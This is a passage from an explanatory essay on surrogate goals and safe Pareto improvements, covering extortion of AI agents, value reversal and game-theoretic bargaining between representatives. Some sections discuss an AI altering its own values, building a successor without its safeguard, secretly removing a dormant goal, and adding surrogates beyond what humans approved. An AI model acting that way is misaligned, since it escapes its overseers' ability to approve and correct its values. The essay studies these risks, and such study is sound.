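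## Whether the agent would keep the added goal

A surrogate goal protects the original goals only as long as the agent keeps it. An agent that can edit its own values, or build a successor with different ones, might drop the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2017 and concluded that it would defeat his own version of the idea.

### A worst outcome made of paper

Yudkowsky was trying to reduce what he calls hyperexistential risk, the risk that an AI produces something worse than quickly killing everyone. He wants an AI to be designed so that no simple error could turn it into one that would do this. An AI that contains a full description of human values fails this test. If an error reversed the sign of its utility function, it would pursue whatever people hate most. Such an AI is also exposed to extortion, because its values make that same outcome the most effective threat against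 it.

One apparent remedy is to add a harmless outcome that the AI ranks below everything else. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a long number on it, computed by applying a standard procedure to the text "Nopenopenope" and adding 17. Extortionists would then threaten to write the number down. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of the utility function, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would still be a catastrophe, but no worse than an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips.

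The paper needs more weight than Alice's platinum sphere. Bob chooses between two threats, so a slight preference for the sphere is enough. But a reversed AI with enough resources for both would cause suffering as well as make paper. It would make only paper if making paper always lowered its score more than any other use of the same resources.

Yudkowsky rejects this remedy because the new utility function is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with this function would want to change it. Almost nobody would write that number on a piece of paper if the AI didn't hate it. The AI can work this out, so it would build a successor that doesn't care about the paper and therefore lacks the protection.

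### When deletion would pay

This argument is strong when the danger is a reversed sign. Under its amended values, the AI considers a universe full of paper worse than one full of suffering, so if its successor might be reversed, it would prefer one that would then cause suffering. The argument is weaker for threats, because an extortionist can still threaten the agent after it deletes its surrogate goal.

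Suppose Alice has adopted U' = U + V and is thinking about removing V from her future self. She judges this by U', her current values. Bob demands 10, and she assigns a loss of 100 to each of her death and the sphere. The table shows her expected losses for two values of P, the chance that Bob is serious.

| What Alice does | P = 30%, by U' | P = 30%, by U | P = 5%, by U' | P = 5%, by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
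| Keeps V | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Deletes V, and Bob knows | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Deletes V, and Bob doesn't know | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If Bob knows that Alice has deleted V, he goes back to threatening her life, which is just as bad by U' as the sphere, so she gains nothing. If he doesn't know, he still threatens to make the sphere, and her future self refuses to pay. At P = 30%, she expects to lose 30 by U' when she could have paid 10. Before the amendment, she would have done best by only pretending to care about the sphere, but now that she does care, she has a reason not to cheat.

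But a small difference could end her indifference to open deletion. If she minds the sphere 1% more than death to give Bob a reason to switch, deleting V could save her up to 0.30 per threat at P = 30%. She would save more if V had attracted extortionists who could never have threatened her life. Measured by U, open deletion brings back the entire expected loss of 5 at P = 5%. So a tiny gain by her amended values could lead her to give up the protection she amended them to gain.

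Yudkowsky considers another patch, choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. If the agent deleted its aversion, nobody would prevent the event. Suppose Alice's surrogate has a 20% chance of happening naturally, and she can prevent it by giving up 1. Keeping V is then worth 19 to her by U'. Deleting V would gain her 0.30 per threat, so she would have to face about 63 threats to gain as much. The patch works only if preventing the event takes continuing attention, since otherwise she could prevent it today and delete V tomorrow.

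The patch also requires careful weighting. Yudkowsky says the AI should spend only a small amount of effort on preventing the event. That is hard to ensure if the AI's values rank the event as the worst possible outcome, because the AI might then spend enormous resources to reduce the chance of the event from one in a million to one in a billion.

### A surrogate for the surrogate

Baumann points out that the amended agent might also add another surrogate goal. Alice now cares about platinum spheres, so she could protect herself from threats to make them by adding W, an aversion to an iridium cube of some exact size. The table shows how much she loses if Bob carries out his threat after each amendment.

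| Alice's values | Bob threatens | Loss by U | Loss by U + V | Loss by U + V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | her life | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| U + V | the sphere | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| U + V + W | the cube | 0 | 0 | 100 |

By U, adding V saves 100 and adding W saves nothing. But Alice uses U + V to decide whether to add W, and by those values adding W saves her as much as adding V did by U, an expected 5 per threat at P = 5%. Once she has W, she has the same reason to add another surrogate, and so on without end. She is more tempted to add surrogates than to delete V, because deleting V would only return the threats to something she minds about as much.

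Judged by U, though, an endless series of surrogates is less dangerous than deletion, because Alice still cares about her life at every step and won't choose a surrogate that endangers it. If Bob hasn't heard about the cube and threatens to make the sphere, she still survives.

A long series of surrogates could still increase what Bob can demand. If each surrogate has to be 1% worse than the last to make him switch, the seventieth will count about twice as much as Alice's life, and at P = 30% he could demand 60 instead of 30. Bob may also stop believing Alice if she announces a new aversion every week, in which case his safest target is the one thing she has always cared about.

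### Fixing the amended values

Baumann doesn't think this problem is insurmountable, and suggests that the agent could care about keeping its amended utility function for its own sake. Suppose Alice counts any further change to her values as a loss of K. If she expects 20 threats at P = 5%, adding W would save her 100 in total, so K must be above 100 to stop her. The larger the threats she expects, the larger K has to be. The penalty also gives her a reason not to remove it, because removing it would count as a change.

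But Bob might be able to use K to threaten Alice as well. If K is 1,000 and Bob can tamper with Alice's values, he can demand up to 300 at P = 30% by threatening to rewrite them. To avoid this, K should cover only the changes that Alice makes herself. These should include the values she gives to a successor, since Yudkowsky's AI gets rid of its aversion by leaving it out of the next system.

A stricter approach is to make further changes to the agent's values impossible. Baumann credits the researcher Johannes Treutlein with the objection that there may be other, undiscovered good reasons to change one's values. Surrogate goals themselves provide an example. If platinum became cheap, threats to make the sphere would become easier, and Alice would be unable to replace the sphere with a better surrogate.

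A ban on changing an AI's values can also take effect before the AI has adopted a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who try to prevent misalignment by prohibiting an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the AI would have nobody to ask and could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with humans.

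While people are available, requiring their approval could work well against both the deletion of V and the endless series of surrogates. They still judge by U, so they have a reason to approve V but no reason to approve W or the removal of V. The proposed exception would not prevent the series if the AI judges new surrogates by its amended values, because it could then add one after another. The AI would need to judge each new surrogate by the values it had before the first amendment.

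### Dormant goals and the return of pretending

A dormant surrogate goal, which switches on only when someone makes a threat, avoids much of this. Between threats, Alice has only her original values. Judged by U, a second surrogate goal would gain her nothing, and she would lose the trigger's protection if she openly removed it. Baumann says the agent seems to have no incentive to remove the trigger while it is still following its initial goals.

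That is true only if threateners would find out. The deletion table also applies to removing the trigger. Judged by U, her best option is to remove it secretly, which saves her the ransom of 10 at P = 30%. A permanent surrogate goal gives her a reason to keep it, but until a dormant one switches on, she has the same incentives as someone who only pretends to have the goal.

Bob would also struggle to notice that Alice had removed the goal, because a dormant goal doesn't affect her ordinary behavior. He would have to inspect the trigger shortly before making his threat, or learn from her refusals. If they deal with each other often, the risk that he would return to death threats may be enough to make her keep the goal, but she has no such reason in a single encounter.

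### A policy without a new goal

An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have judged best in advance, doesn't need V. Suppose Alice is such an agent and cares only about U. Half of the extortionists she might meet have a 30% chance of being serious, the other half have a 5% chance, and all demand 10.

If they know that she treats threats to make the sphere like death threats, they threaten to make the sphere. She pays 10 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so her average loss is 5. If they know that she ignores such threats, they threaten her life. She still pays 10 half the time, but when she refuses, her expected loss is 5, so her average loss is 7.5. She therefore does better by treating sphere threats like death threats. When Bob threatens to make a sphere and is serious enough, she pays, even though she doesn't mind spheres.

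This agent has no V to delete, and a second surrogate would gain it nothing according to U. But the policy, like the dormant version, depends on what threateners can find out. Suppose they discover Alice's real policy with probability q and otherwise trust her claim to take the sphere seriously. On average, she loses 5 if she honours the claim and 7.5q if she secretly plans to ignore the sphere. She should honour it only if q is above two thirds.

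This probably no longer counts as changing the agent's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a surrogate goal as a change in preferences that makes an agent dislike the surrogate outcome for its own sake. By that definition, the updateless Alice has a concession-equivalent policy but no surrogate goal. She ranks outcomes as she did before, and she would never spend money to stop a sculptor from making a sphere. Bob may see no difference between her responses to threats and those of an agent with a surrogate goal, but she keeps the policy for different reasons.

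An agent that isn't already updateless would still have to change how it makes decisions. The Center treats the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment. The agent must be able to keep this resolution when Bob arrives, because an ordinary agent with the same values would then see no point in paying to prevent something harmless.

The three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested on language models also leaves the deciding model's values unchanged, but it has to hide the surrogate threat from that model. An updateless agent could know that the threat was harmless and still respond as if it were real.

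### Values that are safe to reverse

For early AI systems, Yudkowsky prefers to leave out the dangerous information. An AI built for limited tasks could avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved. Or people could train it on examples in which death and everything worse than death have the same label, "bad". If its values were reversed, the AI might still kill everyone, but it would not know which outcomes people consider worse than death. Threatening one of those outcomes would also put no more pressure on it than threatening death, much as with a cap on the utility function.

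But such an AI cannot aim to learn human values in general, because a description of them complete enough to identify the best outcomes also identifies the worst. The solution therefore doesn't suit the system Baumann is concerned about, which has already learned what people value.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, asked a related question that Baumann quotes. Is there a utility function that produces good outcomes when an agent maximises it, but does not produce bad ones when an agent minimises it? Baumann offers surrogate goals as one possible answer. Stuart Armstrong's answer is to choose two excellent outcomes, B1 and B2, and define

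U(B1) = 1, U(B2) = −1, and U = 0 for everything else.

An agent that maximises this function tries to bring about B1, and a reversed agent tries to bring about B2, so either result is excellent. Armstrong adds that this depends on which probabilistic combinations of worlds are possible. Suppose the best available plan for B1 has a 10% chance of success and otherwise ends in catastrophe, while a safer plan has a 9% chance and otherwise leaves the world in decent shape. The agent chooses the first plan because it is more likely to achieve B1, and the agent values the catastrophe and the decent world equally, at 0.

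Armstrong's function gives only limited protection against extortion. A threat to create B2 would be harmless because B2 is an excellent world, but creating such a world is probably much harder than wrecking one. If the agent is certain of reaching B1, an extortionist can threaten a loss of 1 by making B1 impossible, or a loss of 2 by creating B2. Making B1 impossible may well take less effort relative to the pressure it exerts.

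Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. An agent with Armstrong's function expects a reversed successor to create B2, which the agent scores as −1. If it builds a successor that scores B2 as 0, a reversed version of that successor would avoid B1 and be indifferent between all other worlds, including terrible ones. The agent prefers any of those worlds to B2 because it scores them as 0. If it thinks a reversal is possible, it therefore has a reason to remove the −1 from its successor, even though the −1 is what makes a reversed successor safe for people.

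## Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the idea behind surrogate goals to any conflict in which people act through representatives. Both sides may change what their representatives want, and the conflict need not involve a threat. Their main example, the Demand Game, is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert where geologists have just discovered oil.

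Each country either demands the desert or refrains, and it sends either its army or only its leader. If both send armies to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country that sends its army but refrains gives up the desert and defends its own territory. If only one country sends an army, it can invade the other. If neither sends one, both can demand the desert without starting a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the following payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

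| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so both raise armies and only the top left quarter of the table matters. There, each country wants to demand the desert if the other will refrain, and to refrain if the other will demand it. Game theory doesn't settle which of them should refrain.

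The two parliaments leave this decision to expert commissions, whose judgement they trust more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. Even if both commissions are brilliant, the countries may end up at war, because each commission may have good reasons to expect the other side to back down.

Suppose instead that the parliaments allow the commissions to send only leaders, and require them to treat a clash between leaders as if it were war. The commissions then score such a clash as −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. They face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. A commission that would have sent the army to demand the desert now sends the leader to demand it.

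| Choices (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Countries' payoffs with armies | Commissions' scores with leaders | Countries' payoffs with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Like Alice's aversion to platinum spheres, the artificial horror of a leaders' clash preserves the pressure to back down but makes failing to back down harmless.

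### Why the odds of war don't matter

Suppose, for illustration, that each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4. At that probability, demanding and refraining have the same average payoff, 0.75. Demanding brings −3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, while refraining brings 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. War breaks out with probability 1/16. Under the new instructions, each country gets 1 instead of −3 in that case, so its average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

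The parliaments don't have to believe these odds. In every row of the table, both countries do at least as well with leaders as with armies, so the new instructions can't make either worse off, however often each row comes up. If each commission demanded the desert half the time, war would break out in a quarter of cases, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0 to 1. If Aliceland's commission always demanded it and Bobbesia's always refrained, the payoffs would stay at 2 and 0.

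A simpler treaty, in which both countries always refrain, lacks this guarantee. It gives each country 1, which is better than an average of 0.75. But if Aliceland's commission would have won the desert, the treaty leaves Aliceland 1 worse off. To judge whether the treaty is worth signing, Aliceland's parliament would have to predict how the commissions would play, but it appointed a commission because it didn't trust itself to analyse the game.

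Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not put probabilities on what the commissions would do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. A parliament might have several theories about how the commissions think and no idea which is most likely. It can still accept the new instructions if they turn out at least as well as the old ones under every theory.

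### The definition

A game Γ (gamma) gives each player a set of actions and assigns payoffs u to every outcome, or combination of actions. A subset game of Γ keeps only some of the actions and may assign different payoffs to the remaining outcomes, as the parliaments' new instructions do. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives produce when their principals tell them to play Γ. The principals don't know this outcome in advance, so Π(Γ) is a random variable, though they may not be able to assign probabilities to its values.

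A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. A subset game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, for every player,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. Both sides of the inequality use u, the principals' original payoffs. The altered payoffs influence what the representatives do in Γˢ, but they aren't used to judge whether the result is an improvement. For example, a commission may get −3 under its altered payoffs while its country gets 1 under the original ones.

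The word "safe" means that the Pareto improvement is certain. DiGiovanni informally describes an SPI as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off regardless of their original strategies. The formal definition also allows some or all of them to be just as well off as before, so a game counts as a trivial SPI on itself.

Certainty is a demanding standard here because it requires comparing two outcomes, only one of which will happen. Suppose the commissions choose by rolling dice, separately in each game. The odds would be the same with leaders as with armies, and both countries would do at least as well on average as under the old instructions. But Aliceland might get 0 under the new instructions when it would have got 2 under the old ones. The new instructions are a true SPI only if the dice would land the same way in both games.

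Some SPIs are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary representatives both defect, so telling them both to cooperate is an SPI. Finding an SPI is harder in the Demand Game because nobody knows what the representatives would do by default.

### Matching outcomes between games

To show that one game is an SPI on another, we need to know how the representatives' choices in the two games are related. Let Φ (phi) be a rule that assigns to each outcome a of Γ a set Φ(a) of outcomes in another game Γ′. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this an outcome correspondence, and write Γ ~Φ Γ′, if

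Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the representatives would produce outcome a in the first game, they will produce some outcome in Φ(a) in the second game, Γ′. If Φ(a) is empty, a never happens. If Φ(a) contains every outcome of Γ′, the correspondence is true but uninformative.

The Demand Game needs two correspondences. The first links the full game to a smaller one in which the countries can send only armies. It matches each of the four outcomes in which both countries send armies to itself, and the other twelve to the empty set. The second matches an army that makes a demand to a leader who makes one, and an army that makes no demand to a leader who makes none. Together they form a correspondence from the full game to the parliaments' new one.

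A correspondence Φ is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome a of Γ, each outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every player under the original payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ exactly when some Pareto-improving correspondence links Γ to Γˢ.

Suppose first that such a correspondence Φ exists. Let a be what the representatives would do in Γ, and let b be what they would do in Γˢ. By the definition of a correspondence, b is in Φ(a). Everything in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every player, so b is too. This holds whatever a and b turn out to be, so Γˢ is an SPI.

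For the other direction, suppose Γˢ is an SPI. Define Φ(a) as the set of all outcomes in Γˢ that are at least as good as a for every player. Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. Since Γˢ is an SPI, b is always at least as good as a for every player, so b is always in Φ(a). Φ is therefore an outcome correspondence, which completes the proof.

The second direction means that every SPI comes with a claim about how play in the two games is related. Occasionally the claim is trivial. If one outcome is best for everyone, telling the representatives to choose it is an SPI whatever they would otherwise have done. The Demand Game has no such outcome, because each country most prefers to invade the other successfully, so the parliaments need to know something about how their commissions would play.

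### Two assumptions about representatives

One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer first assume that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action doesn't affect how they play the rest of the game. We can then remove dominated actions one after another, as we did when we dropped the leaders from the Demand Game.

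Game theorists rarely dispute this assumption for a one-off game in which the players can't bind themselves. It becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments, delegate again or play the game repeatedly. Suppose the commissions could sign their own binding agreement to leave the armies at home and share the desert. Each country would then get 1 through actions that the assumption rules out. In that case, the parliaments' new instructions might make one country worse off, because a commission that backs down alone leaves its country with 0.

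The assumption doesn't extend to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative but sometimes equally good. In some games, the final outcome depends on the order in which these actions are removed. Extending the assumption to them would therefore imply that the representatives are certain to choose one outcome and also certain to choose a different one.

The second assumption concerns isomorphic games, which are the same except for the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs. Two games with payoffs u and u′ are isomorphic if we can match each player's actions one to one so that, for every player i and every outcome a,

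uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ

where λᵢ is a positive number and cᵢ is any constant. For the armies and the leaders, λᵢ is 1 and cᵢ is 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways once all strictly dominated actions are gone.

Some games have more than one possible match, or isomorphism. For example, rock–paper–scissors matches itself if we turn rock into paper, paper into scissors and scissors into rock. If every match had to describe how the representatives play, a representative who chose rock would also have to choose paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires only that one of the matches be correct. The principals don't have to know which one, because if one match between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

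One objection to the second assumption is that names can matter. People often coordinate on a Schelling point even when the payoffs give them no reason to prefer it. A commission might hesitate to start a war but readily send a leader to make a demand, even if its contract makes a clash of leaders just as bad for it. Suppose neither commission would have sent an army, but Aliceland's would send a leader. Bobbesia then gets 0 instead of 1, so the new instructions have hurt it.

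Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision belongs in the description of the game. The assumption then applies only if we can translate the context along with the actions. This keeps the assumption consistent, but it also means the assumption applies to fewer real conflicts. Because of the same difficulty, the three-step method for language models hid burning threats from the model that made the decision.

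A small change to the game can make these assumptions insufficient to establish an SPI. Suppose Aliceland has a second way to attack, with the same payoffs as the first when Bobbesia has an army and slightly different ones when it doesn't. Removing dominated actions now leaves Aliceland with three actions, but it has only two ways of sending its leader, so the actions can't be matched one to one. Further assuming that representatives treat duplicate actions as one would restore the match.

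Oesterheld and Conitzer show informally that the two assumptions are compatible by describing representatives who satisfy both. Each representative has a book with one game on each page and a recommended action for that game. No two pages contain isomorphic games. To play any game, the representative removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what remains, and follows its recommendation. If a game calls for random choices, we can imagine that the printer rolled the dice when making the book, so the representative doesn't need to roll fresh dice during play.

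The two representatives may own different books. If both books recommend demanding the desert, the commissions go to war by default, but under the new instructions they have a harmless clash of leaders. The SPI therefore doesn't require the representatives to coordinate well, or even to reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Searching for an SPI

In the Demand Game, we can look for an SPI by matching each country's two surviving army actions to two different actions among its original four. Each country can do this in 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations. Only two of these leave neither country worse off in any outcome. One changes nothing, and the other replaces both armies with leaders.

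The number of combinations grows very quickly in larger games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI, using only their two assumptions, is NP-complete, even with two players. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof takes a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether one network contains a copy of another, and encodes the networks as payoff tables, so a fast way to find SPIs would also be a fast way to find the copy.

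The difficulty of the search depends mostly on how many actions remain after dominated ones are removed. If the players have m actions between them before the removal and l after it, the search takes time proportional to at most mˡ. The Demand Game has m = 8 and l = 4. Doubling m while l stays at 4 multiplies this limit by 16, which is manageable, but the search soon becomes impractical if l grows along with m.

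The search is much easier if the representatives can coordinate perfectly. Suppose the countries can send only armies, so they have no harmless actions to use as substitutes. The parliaments can have each commission write "demand" or "refrain" on a slip of paper, and score it as though it were a real decision about the army. If both commissions write "demand", the countries do something else, such as both refraining. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such stand-ins token strategies. The principals decide what each combination of tokens leads to, which can be a lottery over several outcomes.

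With tokens, the principals can replace one bad outcome without finding a match for the whole game. For every outcome that might occur, they check whether some lottery over the game's outcomes would be better for at least one player and worse for none. If so, they substitute the lottery and have a strict SPI. If no outcome can be improved, no strict SPI exists. Each check is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, so the whole search takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. The method needs only the second assumption, but the principals must know which outcomes could occur.

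The representatives also have to choose in two rounds, first selecting tokens and then carrying out the result together. This extra coordination must not change what the outcomes are worth, as it could in the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who doesn't swerve wins the admiration of his friends. If the drivers agreed in advance to replace any crash with a coin toss, his friends would have no reason to admire him, because he would no longer be risking a crash.

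Even with tokens, the safety requirement rules out many agreements. In the illustration where each commission demands with probability 1/4, a treaty based on average payoffs could give Aliceland as much as 1.25 and leave Bobbesia with its default of 0.75. An SPI can't do this, because it can't take the desert from Bobbesia in the cases where Bobbesia would have won it. It can change only the one case in sixteen that ends in war. If the countries replaced war with Aliceland getting the desert, the averages would be about 1.06 for Aliceland and 0.94 for Bobbesia. They would still have to agree on which replacement to use.

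### Instructions that depend on each other

Neither parliament can safely give the new instructions on its own. If Aliceland tells its commission to leave the army at home whatever Bobbesia does, Bobbesia can send its army and get 5, while Aliceland gets −5.

A country could also cheat without an army. Suppose both commissions may send only leaders, but Aliceland secretly tells its commission to count a clash of leaders at its true value of 1. Demanding now gives Aliceland 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia demands, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains, so its commission always demands. If Bobbesia's commission finds out, it will always back down and let Aliceland have the desert, because it still scores a clash as −3 and backing down as 0.

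The instructions therefore have to be public, binding and conditional on each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer model them as computer programs. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game.

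An SPI needs one more type of command, which tells the representative to play a given game using its own judgement. In the Demand Game, each parliament can submit this program: if the other country's program is identical to this one, play the leaders' game with the altered scores; otherwise, send the army to demand the desert.

If both countries submit it, each gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on what the commissions do. If Bobbesia submits anything else, Aliceland's army demands the desert, and Bobbesia's best reply is to have an army and not demand the desert, which gives it 0. Bobbesia therefore can't gain by deviating, and the parliaments can see this without estimating how the commissions will play.

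Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for every SPI, there is a program equilibrium in which the representatives play it, provided that the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff. This is the payoff a player can still get when the others try to minimize it. Without this condition, a player might prefer even the worst punishment to the SPI, so the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it from deviating.

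In Sen's and Raub's work, players change their preferences to commit themselves to cooperating. In an SPI, by contrast, the conditional programs provide the commitment, and the altered preferences ensure that the representatives bargain as they would have anyway.

Requiring identical programs is risky because if the two texts differ by even a comma, both countries send their armies to demand the desert and end up at war. The 2021 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer requires only an "analogous" program, but then the parliaments need a reliable test of what counts as analogous. A milder fallback would let the commissions play the original game whenever the programs differ. But Bobbesia could then order its commission to invade no matter what, and Aliceland's commission, seeing this order, would back down.

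The parties could avoid the matching problem with a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed it. Human representatives' contracts could also refer to one another, so that Aliceland bases its commission on the altered scores only if Bobbesia does the same. For software agents, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect.

### Improvements by one side alone

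Sometimes a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) requires only one player to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral SPI and introduce it with two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or refrain. Robot 2 manages the resource and can either give free access or control access tightly, which slows both robots down. The simple version has these payoffs, with Robot 1's owner listed first:

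| | Robot 2 controls access | Robot 2 gives free access |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 steals | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Robot 1 refrains | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing is always better for Robot 1's owner, so Robot 2 controls access and the owners get 1 and 2. If she commits her robot not to steal, Robot 2 gives it free access and both owners get 4. This takes only an ordinary commitment, not a change to what her robot values.

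In the Complicated Temptation Game, each robot must also choose between two projects. The robots work better when they choose the same project, but the first owner prefers Project 1 and the second prefers Project 2. In the journal version, the first owner gets the following payoffs when her robot steals and the other controls access.

| | Robot 2 works on Project 1 | Robot 2 works on Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
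| Robot 1 works on Project 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot 1 works on Project 2 | 1 | 2 |

If Robot 1 refrains from stealing and Robot 2 gives free access, both owners do at least as well as before for any given choice of projects. But ending the theft may change which projects the robots choose. Honest work might increase the first owner's benefit by a different proportion on each project, which could make her robot insist more strongly on Project 1. The second owner might then get the project he likes less and be worse off than with the theft.

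To prevent this, the first owner forbids her robot to steal and tells it to keep scoring the projects by the four numbers in the table, whatever the projects are now worth to her. The second owner's payoffs all rise by 1, which preserves the isomorphism. The robots therefore face the same choice between projects as before. By the two assumptions, they settle it in the same way, and both owners do at least as well as they would have. The second owner doesn't have to change his robot's instructions.

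But if only the first owner can commit, she might do better by ordering her robot to work honestly on Project 1. Robot 2's best response would be to join it there with free access. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this analysis fits many situations, but they point out that the second owner may not go along with it. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the proposal or leave both with nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second person accepts almost nothing, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split.

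The second owner may have a similar sense of fairness, or a way to bind himself to punishing commitments that leave him worse off. He may also want a reputation for resisting coercion. None of this gives him a reason to resist SPIs, since a reputation for accepting them would benefit him.

A surrogate goal is also a one-sided change. Alice changes what her representative values, or what she values herself, while Bob keeps pursuing his own interests. If the platinum sphere works as intended, outcomes correspond as follows, where θ is again Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat.

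| Without the surrogate goal | With the surrogate goal | Alice's payoff by U | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob makes no threat | Bob makes no threat | 0, still 0 | 0, still 0 |
| He threatens her life and she pays | He threatens to make the sphere and she pays | −10, still −10 | 10, still 10 |
| He threatens her life, she refuses, and he kills her | He threatens to make the sphere, she refuses, and he makes it | −100, now 0 | θ, still θ |
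| He threatens her life, she refuses, and he drops the threat | He threatens to make the sphere, she refuses, and he drops the threat | 0, still 0 | 0, still 0 |

Neither Alice nor Bob is worse off in any row, so the surrogate goal is an SPI if the correspondence holds with certainty. It would still be an SPI if Bob sometimes threatened Alice's life, as long as they both then behaved as they would have without the surrogate goal. The correspondence can match one outcome to several, and Alice would be no worse off when Bob threatened her life than she was before.

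The two assumptions about representatives don't quite guarantee this correspondence. If both threats are equally profitable for Bob, neither strictly dominates the other, so we can't rule out the death threat. Suppose he gets 10 if Alice pays, loses 5 if he carries out a threat, and gets 0 if he leaves her alone. We could make the sphere strictly better for him by changing the first two payoffs to 10.1 and −4.9. But leaving her alone is still worth 0, and no change of scale or zero point turns 10, −5 and 0 into 10.1, −4.9 and 0, so the new game is no longer isomorphic to the old one. This problem doesn't arise with the robots because all of the second owner's payoffs rise by the same amount.

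The small advantage could tempt Bob to threaten Alice when he would otherwise have left her alone, and she might then pay 10 instead of nothing. To count the surrogate goal as an SPI, we have to assume either that Bob chooses the sphere when he is indifferent or that the advantage is too small to affect whether he makes a threat.

Larger advantages can break the guarantee even if Bob makes no additional threats. In the earlier example from Baumann's bargaining model, switching to the sphere raised Alice's payment from 20 to 22.5. She may still gain on average, but she pays more whenever they reach a deal, so her surrogate goal is not an SPI.

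## Whether the parties would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

An SPI leaves nobody worse off once everyone uses it, but each party must still decide whether to take part. A country might refuse because it expects the other side to demand more once a clash has become harmless. The two countries might also favour different SPIs and fail to agree on one.

### Choosing among several improvements

Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia are about to fight over land worth 100. Aliceland has a 70% chance of winning, and the war would cost each country 50. On average, war gives Aliceland 20 and Bobbesia −20. If they instead held a lottery with the same odds, or accepted the result of a simulated war, Aliceland would get 70 on average and Bobbesia 30. If they tossed a fair coin for the land, each would get 50 on average.

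Both replacements beat war for both countries, but Aliceland prefers the lottery and Bobbesia prefers the coin. If each accepts only its favourite, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The countries again face the kind of bargaining that the SPI was supposed to make harmless.

One of the game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík's objections to surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) was that the parties might not agree on an SPI. Oesterheld replied that this is a limitation but matters less in the conflicts that inspired surrogate goals, where any SPI that cannot be improved further makes one terrible outcome far better.

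The reply is right when the conflict is bad enough. In the example above, Bobbesia could hold out for a lottery that gives it 80 and Aliceland 20, and Aliceland would gain nothing over war. But if war did 1,000 units of damage to each country, even giving up all the land would be hundreds of units better than fighting. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could then accept any SPI the other side demands, as long as it can't be safely improved on. This avoids the disaster, but it gives the other side a reason to demand everything.

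### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that each player would choose without a prior agreement. The players assign probabilities to what others will do and maximise their expected payoffs. Each submits a program that can read the other's program. The players' beliefs may be wrong, so their programs can conflict.

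In one example, Alice's AI assistant and Bob's AI assistant arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same time slot.

| What the assistants pick | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
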